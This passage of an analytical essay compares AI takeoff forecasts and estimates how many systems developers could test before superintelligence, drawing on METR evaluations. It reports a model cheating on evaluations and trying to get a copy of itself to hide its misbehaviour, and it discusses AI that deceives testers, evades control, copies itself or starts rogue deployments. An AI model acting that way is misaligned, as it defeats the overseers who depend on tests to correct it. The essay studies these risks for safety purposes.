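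| Forethought | ASARA | None | Years of progress | Fixed compute; no pauses | 1 year | 57% chance of at least 3, 18% of at least 10 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | None | OOMs of effective compute | The company goes as fast as possible | 1 year | About 5 (median) |
| Situational Awareness | Automated researchers equal to perhaps 100 million people | "Vastly superhuman" AI | OOMs of algorithmic progress | Experiments compete for limited compute | 1 year or less | About 5 |
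| Epoch AI | Automated AI research | The point where a lack of compute stops the acceleration | OOMs of software efficiency | Fixed compute | Cannot be converted | Less than about 1 |

On this scale, the forecasts of a fast takeoff are closer together than they first appear. Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt both expect about five years of progress in the first year after their starting points. Interpolating between Forethought's published probabilities gives a median of between three and four years. *AI 2027* predicts about nine years by Davidson's conversion, or perhaps four by the other conversion (author's arithmetic). Because the choice of conversion can change *AI 2027*'s figure by more than a factor of two, we can't be confident that it predicts the fastest progress of the four.

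Some of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the units. Aschenbrenner's "decade" of progress in a year counts only algorithms and is worth about half as much as the ten years that Davidson attributes to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also seems to require about six times as much progress as Davidson says, because its 118 years assume a company that adds no staff or chips.

Even the AI Futures Project's model can be loosely compared. If going from SC to ASI equals ten years of progress, and going from AC to SC adds about one, then Lifland's settings give a 26% chance of 11 years of progress in less than a year. Forethought's 18% for ten years is fairly close, particularly since the AI Futures Project lets compute grow. But the December definition of ASI differs from the one Davidson converted, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

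The amount of progress counted as a year can also depend on when the forecast was made. Forethought's speed-ups are relative to progress between 2020 and 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about eight before. A forecaster today who counted in years at the newer pace could describe Forethought's ten years of progress as five or six (author's arithmetic) while expecting the same outcome.

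### Whether more researchers can make up for limited compute

Erdil and Barnett still disagree with the other forecasters after conversion. They think software research needs both researchers and data from experiments, and that having far more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Forethought sets it to 1. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, but cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It says the explosion would end in less than one OOM with a value this low.

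The difference between 1 and 0.7 sounds small. To see why it matters, let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 before automation and equally important. With an elasticity of 1, total research effort is

L^(1/2) × C^(1/2)

and with an elasticity of 0.7 it is

(½L^(−3/7) + ½C^(−3/7))^(−7/3).

If AI multiplies labour by 900 while compute stays fixed, research effort rises 30-fold in the first case but only about 4.5-fold in the second, where even infinite labour would raise it only about fivefold (author's arithmetic). ASARA would already provide most of that fivefold gain, so better AI would add hardly any research effort, while the remaining improvements kept getting harder to find.

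Software could continue to improve after that, but progress would slow until the company got more chips. Erdil and Barnett's limit of one OOM therefore applies to the acceleration, not to all the software progress possible in a year. Even with this limit, they think companies will automate work across the whole economy, perhaps before they can fully automate research, and that economic growth could become ten times faster or more.

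Epoch AI's evidence is weak, as it acknowledges, and it can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. It notes that, of the fields it studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, which suggests that experiments matter. Programmers have also been automating parts of their own work for decades without causing an explosion. Neither observation shows how research would respond to 900 times the labour. The figure from manufacturing may not transfer to research, because researchers can often answer the same question with a smaller experiment, while a factory worker can't usually switch to a smaller machine.

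Situational Awareness argues that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. Some of Aschenbrenner's colleagues agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. The best counterargument he has heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies if extra research effort is so valuable. Academics have far fewer chips than those companies, so a compute bottleneck would explain this well.

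Surveys of researchers can't easily settle the question. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guess for researchers at leading companies was 40%. If research speed is research effort raised to the power 0.6, Forethought's allowance for duplicated work, the formulas above predict 50% with an elasticity of 1 and 43% with 0.7, which are far too close for such a survey to distinguish. For 900 times the labour, the same formulas predict speed-ups of 7.7 and 2.5 (author's arithmetic). Forecasters who agree about everything they can observe today could therefore still disagree by a factor of three about the speed of automated research.

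### Disagreement about returns to research

Forecasters also disagree about r, the returns to research. Forethought puts it at 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland originally put it at 4. Converting both forecasts to years of progress doesn't remove this disagreement, because it is partly about how much a more capable researcher can do that a larger number of ordinary researchers can't.

With Forethought's median settings, a constant r and no ceiling on software, ten years of progress would take these lengths of time (author's arithmetic).

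| r | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 10 months |
| 4 | Less than 3 months |

By comparison, raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32, Forethought's full range, would shorten the time at an r of 1.2 from about 41 months to less than three (author's arithmetic). The initial speed-up matters, but a modest fall in r below 1 has a greater effect than anything else in the model.

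Erdil and Barnett are closer to Forethought on r than their conclusion suggests. Epoch AI's earlier research found that if researchers' effort were the only input, a self-sustaining software explosion would be about as likely as not. Forethought gives a roughly 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first. Erdil and Barnett differ from Forethought mainly over whether such an estimate still holds once the supply of chips is fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that compute for experiments will hold research back, but still expect r to stay well above 1.

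### The objection of false precision

One reader of Forethought's paper objected that the forecast looked far more rigorous than the evidence behind it. One of the paper's guesses is that a learning algorithm better than the brain's might bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. The reader asked why the gain couldn't be 300-fold or three-million-fold, since the known limits of physics barely constrain it. The paper's estimate of how far software can improve depends on such guesses, and the reader worried that people in a hurry would see 40 pages of modelling and assume that the headline numbers had real evidence behind them.

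Davidson agreed that this guess was especially poorly grounded and that a much wider range for the ceiling would be reasonable. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim. But he defended using a model. The model is only four lines of code, and the paper is long because he tried to estimate each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see how the result changes, which they can't do with a forecast based on intuition. He also thought some of the evidence, such as how much less efficiently AI learns than people do, was relevant to the size of the explosion.

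Davidson's reply works better for his forecast of three years of progress in one year than for his forecast of ten years in one, which he uses to judge *AI 2027*. When he raised the top of his range for improvement beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%. A bad guess about that upper limit would therefore undermine only the ten-year forecast.

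The objection applies even more strongly to the conversion of *AI 2027*, because the conversion adds guesses about rank, effective compute and the last four years to the guesses already in the model. Davidson ends his explanation of the six years with "Of course, this is all very rough!" Kokotajlo considers the AI Futures Project's model the best available, but trusts its forecasts of takeoff less than its forecasts of when takeoff will start.

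Excluding the stress test, the changes above put *AI 2027*'s pace between SC and SIAR at 3 to 13 times that of recent years. Quoting Davidson's figure of nine without this range makes the comparison sound much more certain than he does.

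## Counting the systems that could be evaluated

Davidson attributes to *AI 2027* a pace of ten years of progress in 13 months, which by our calculation is a year of progress about every 40 days. A developer who found a fault in one system would have about that long to correct it before AI made another year of progress. None of the takeoff forecasts gives the number of systems that developers could test along the way, but we can estimate it from how long the takeoff lasts, how much progress occurs and how long each round of testing takes.

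### What makes a system evaluable

A new AI system adds to learning by trial only if it differs enough from the last one for testers to learn something from it, exists long enough for them to test it, and produces test results before the developer has fixed the design of its successor.

Many new models fail the first condition. For example, we would probably learn little more from testing both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro than from testing one. A year of progress at the recent rate is a convenient minimum gap between tested models, since a gap that large is clear on broad measures of ability.

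The second condition is harder to apply to systems that never stop learning, such as Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, which changes every day. A company can save one day's version and test it for months, but by the time the tests end, nobody uses that version any more. The results are still useful if the current version is less than a step ahead of the saved one.

The third condition depends on how the developer schedules its work. If it starts training the next system while testers are still examining the last one, their findings can only help with the system after next, and a fault may remain for an extra generation. A developer can avoid this by waiting for the results, but Forethought's forecast, for one, assumes that developers won't wait.

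### The count

Let T be the calendar length of a takeoff and c the evaluation cycle, which is the time needed to train a system, test it and act on the results. Let D be the amount of progress in the takeoff and s the smallest step worth testing. The number of evaluable systems is then roughly

N = min(T/c, D/s)

rounded down. T/c is the number of cycles that fit into the time available, and D/s is the number of steps that fit into the progress. The smaller of the two sets the limit.

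For *AI 2027*, T is 13 months and D is ten years of progress using Davidson's conversion. With a three-month cycle and one-year steps, T/c is 4.3 and D/s is 10, so developers could evaluate four systems, each about 2.5 years of progress beyond the last. With a one-month cycle, they could evaluate ten. The table shows the same calculation for the other forecasts, also with one-year steps (author's arithmetic).

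| Stretch | T, in months | D, in years of progress | Systems with a three-month cycle | Progress between them | Systems with a one-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, SC to ASI | 13 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 years | 10 |
| The same, converted from human-only years | 13 | 4 | 4 | 1 year | 4 |
| *AI 2027*, SAR to ASI | 9 | 8.6 | 3 | 2.9 years | 8 |
| Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner | 12 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 years | 5 |
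| Forethought's three years in one | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| Ten years of progress over five calendar years | 60 | 10 | 10 | 1 year | 10 |

With a three-month cycle, all the fast forecasts imply three or four systems that could be evaluated. They differ by a factor of three in how much progress they expect, so they differ in how much progress separates one system from the next. Erdil and Barnett's limit of less than one year of progress implies no systems to evaluate, but only because AI would not change enough during the acceleration to need a new round of testing.

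The number of evaluable systems means little without the amount of progress between them. If AI keeps improving at about twice its earlier rate, as METR estimates it recently has at Anthropic, the next 13 months will contain a little over two years of progress at the earlier rate and only two evaluable systems. The *AI 2027* takeoff has four, but the change between one system and the next is two and a half times as large (author's arithmetic).

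A company would need at least 30 months to evaluate all ten systems on a three-month cycle, so it would have to stretch the *AI 2027* takeoff by 17 months (author's arithmetic). Stretching the takeoff to five years would not increase the number of systems it could evaluate, because D/s is already the limit.

The formula leaves out the system that starts the takeoff, which developers could also test, and it can include the superintelligence at the end, when any lessons may come too late. An error of one matters more when the total is three or four than when it is ten.

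Having several companies developing AI doesn't multiply the count. Tests on four companies' best models can show whether a fault is common or peculiar to one company's methods, but if the models are about equally capable, the tests provide little information about AI a year further on.

### What acceleration does to the gaps

The examples so far have spread progress evenly over the takeoff, but in *AI 2027* it speeds up. Suppose the research speed-up takes four months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is about the ratio in the scenario's underlying model. The doublings then take 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.96 months, and so on. However many there are, they all finish within 13.3 months, and all those from the fifth onwards fit into the last 3.2 months (author's arithmetic).

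This table (author's arithmetic) shows what a developer would find by testing a system every three months on that path, starting from the speed-up of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to a superhuman coder.

| Month of test | Research speed-up | Doublings since the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 44 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 440 | 3.3 |

In month 9 the developer would test a system with a speed-up of 25, a bit beyond a superhuman AI researcher. The next system it tested, three months later, would have a speed-up of 250, well past a superintelligent AI researcher. ASI, with a speed-up of 2,000, would arrive about three weeks after that.

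Acceleration can also reduce the number of systems. If a step is one doubling of the speed-up, the path from 5 to 2,000 contains 8.6 steps, and the formula gives eight systems with a one-month cycle. But the first step takes four months, during which there is nothing new to test, and near the end several steps pass within one cycle. Only six systems would be at least a full step and a full month apart. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, which developers reach only if progress is fairly steady (author's arithmetic).

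If each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before, as in the AI Futures Project's median case for research taste, the same path would take more than six years. Even a three-month cycle would then be short enough to test every step (author's arithmetic).

### Shorter training runs

The evaluation cycle includes the time it takes to train a system, which automated researchers could shorten. Forethought's main model doesn't track individual training runs, but Forethought also ran a variant in which the developer repeatedly trains new systems from scratch.

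In this variant, AI improves when researchers find better software and the company then trains a new system with it. If research becomes twice as fast but training takes as long as before, training starts to limit the pace of progress. The company can prevent this by using some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner rather than to make the system more capable. For example, a method that halves the computation needed for a given level of ability can produce an equally capable system in half the time.

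Forethought assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. When progress is accelerating, software has to double five times before the pace doubles, as a rough median. With retraining it has to double six times, because the company uses one of the doublings to shorten training. Retraining hardly changes the forecast. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of ten years in one was 19% with it and 17% without. This is partly because retraining also softens a slowdown, since a company whose progress is slowing can use longer training runs.

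Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rougher research note, examines the same problem and finds much longer delays in some cases. It estimates that training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. In its simple analysis, retraining likewise means that software must double six times instead of five before the pace doubles, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very fast takeoff, retraining raises the number of doublings from one to two, which slows acceleration much more.

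The note also includes a spreadsheet model in which companies haven't shortened their training runs before research becomes fully automated. By then, software progress is about ten times as fast as today, but the first training run still takes 100 days. The table gives the number of months until AI capability becomes infinite in the model. Real software would reach some limit before that.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
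|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

On these figures, a takeoff of less than ten months is unlikely unless companies shorten their training runs in advance or get most of their improvement from changes that need no new training run, such as better prompting or tools. All this assumes a company can finish a run faster by using more chips at once. If it can't, retraining could delay a takeoff much more.

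Slow training helps testers. In the middle row, a developer on a three-month cycle could complete one cycle in the five-month takeoff and five cycles in the 16-month one (author's arithmetic). In the spreadsheet, however, the company retrains its AI continually, so the AI, like Agent-2, would have no natural stopping points, and the developer would have to choose which versions to test.

Shortening training runs shortens the evaluation cycle only up to a point, because testing still takes time. Suppose the first system takes three months to train and one month to test, and each later system takes half as long to train as the last. A company could then train and test seven systems in 13 months. Training the seventh would take less than two days, but testing it would still take a month. If each round of testing took 11 weeks, the company could train and test only three systems in the same 13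 months (author's arithmetic, with invented training times).

### How long real evaluations take

Developers and outside testers examine models before release, but they seldom publish how many days this takes. METR dates its evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 7 August and 19 November 2025, the days OpenAI released those models. The tests must therefore have finished in time to inform the releases, although OpenAI had already trained the models by then. METR's next evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came more than seven months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. METR measures time horizons for more models than it fully evaluates, but a developer can't learn much from a time horizon about whether a model is deceptive.

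METR's broader assessments have clearer dates. METR researchers spent four weeks studying AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR published the results nine weeks after the assessment ended.

METR's later assessment of research speed at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published it on the same day as its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

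An earlier review by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of this kind. METR originally concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this, but published its review three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The author calculated the last column of this table.

| Subject of METR's assessment | Starting point | Publication | Time between |
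|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Release, 5 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Agents inside four companies | Start of assessment, 16 February 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Anthropic's models of 15 July | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Research speed at Anthropic | Start of assessment, 12 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 12 weeks |

These intervals exaggerate how long a company waits to learn of problems, because it can find out before the public does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's account of the Anthropic assessment, during which two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's staff. Some of the delay also comes from agreeing on what to publish, including what to redact from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

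Even so, a three-month cycle looks optimistic for this kind of assessment, because the intervals leave out the time to train a system and correct its faults. METR's four-company assessment began in February, and the next exercise listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* began in August. A six-month cycle would allow two systems to be evaluated in *AI 2027*'s 13 months, with about five years of progress between them (author's arithmetic).

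Anthropic already produces new models faster than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. That is about one every five or six weeks, while METR's assessment of the company's research speed took 11 weeks. METR wasn't looking for faults in these models, but a search for faults that took as long would have finished after Anthropic had trained all three, too late to change any of them.

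None of the three models was a full step beyond the one before it. Five or six weeks yield about a fifth of a year of progress at twice the historical pace, and would yield almost a whole year at *AI 2027*'s average pace (author's arithmetic). If companies could keep finishing models this often during a takeoff, training would come close to fitting the one-month cycle, and the cycle's length would depend mainly on testing.

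More time doesn't always produce a clear answer. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's researchers were still unsure whether anything would soon slow the company's progress, because their view had changed several times as they received more detailed information.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in another way, because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts. The 95% interval for the 71-hour figure was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust and judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That judgment was reasonable for a model that came a few months after its predecessor,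 but it would be much less reassuring if years of progress separated the two.

AI could do some of the testing itself. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that this review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. Companies can also watch how their own staff's AI agents behave in daily use, as OpenAI did with Sol. This doesn't require a separate testing period.

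Designing new tests has been harder to automate. In November 2026 METR asked AI models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Automated researchers would presumably design tests better than today's models do. But if test design requires judgement that AI acquires late, research could speed up well before testing does.

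### Whether lessons carry over

Testing a system helps developers learn by trial only if the results also apply to the next system, and testers already rely on results carrying over. In August 2025 METR concluded that GPT-5 and small improvements on it were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, METR applied the earlier conclusion to the new model because its measured ability was in line with the existing trend, and because OpenAI had not changed its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world in ways that mattered for those risks.

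The systems in *AI 2027* would not meet these conditions. A tester who had found Agent-4 safe would have little reason to assume the same of the largely rewritten Agent-5, even if it were only slightly more capable.

The more serious objection is that developers might learn nothing about the most important danger, even from a large number of tests. People can correct today's systems whether or not the systems cooperate. A company may eventually build one that could prevent correction by deceiving its testers, copying itself elsewhere or disabling the controls. If such a system had harmful aims, it might behave well in every test until it had a real opportunity to escape. Earlier systems never had that opportunity, so their good behaviour would be poor evidence of what this one would do. Developers also couldn't learn from the first failure if it left them unable to correct anything afterwards.

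The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains evidence for and against this. METR observed that the model was aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI had seen it try to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of its misbehaviour. However, METR found it reassuring that these faults were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that pre-release testing alone couldn't rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

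The best reply to the objection is that closely spaced systems require less trust at each step. If the first system able to escape is only slightly more capable than one that developers have tested thoroughly, something new is less likely to have appeared between them.

This is right only under some assumptions. Suppose a safeguard that works on one system has a 10% chance of failing on a system that is one year of progress more advanced, and every additional year adds the same risk. The chance of failure over a gap of 2.5 years is 23%. But over the whole ten years, the chance that the safeguard never fails is 35%, whether developers test ten systems or four. More frequent testing lets developers discover a failure sooner and repair the safeguard before the next step, but it doesn't by itself make failures rarer. The most important failure is therefore the one they can't repair, on the first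 system able to escape. The table shows the chance of that failure under three assumptions (author's arithmetic, with invented risks).

| How the risk depends on the gap | Systems one year apart | Systems 2.5 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Each year adds the same risk | 10% | 23% |
| Risk rises with the square of the gap | 10% | 48% |
| The gap is irrelevant, only the ability to escape matters | 50% | 50% |

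Closer spacing would help a lot only if one of the first two rows is roughly right, faults appear in weaker systems that can't yet hide them, and developers remove the causes of those faults instead of training the systems to conceal them. If developers actually teach concealment, each additional test-and-correct cycle could make the final system more dangerous.

The third row is right only if gaining the ability to escape changes a system's behaviour abruptly and testers can't convincingly fake the opportunity beforehand. If testers could persuade a weaker system that it had a real chance to escape, they might see how it would behave before it could do any harm. A system that reasons about its test environment is harder to fool, so the objection gets stronger as AI improves.

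The ability to escape may also develop gradually. In early 2026 METR thought that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. There may therefore be a series of systems with a limited ability to escape, which developers could learn from. They may not have long to do so, because METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

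Greenblatt's main estimate of when control becomes impossible puts about 1.7 years of progress between AI that strict measures might barely control and AI that would probably defeat fairly ordinary ones. Systems one year of progress apart would always include at least one within this range, while systems 2.5 years apart would miss it about a third of the time. If AI improves as fast as some of his other comparisons suggest, the range covers only half a year of progress, and the chance of testing a system within it falls to 50% with one-year gaps and 20% with 2.5-year gaps (author's arithmetic). The odds would be worse still in an accelerating takeoff if AI passed through this range near the end, where the gaps between tests are widest.
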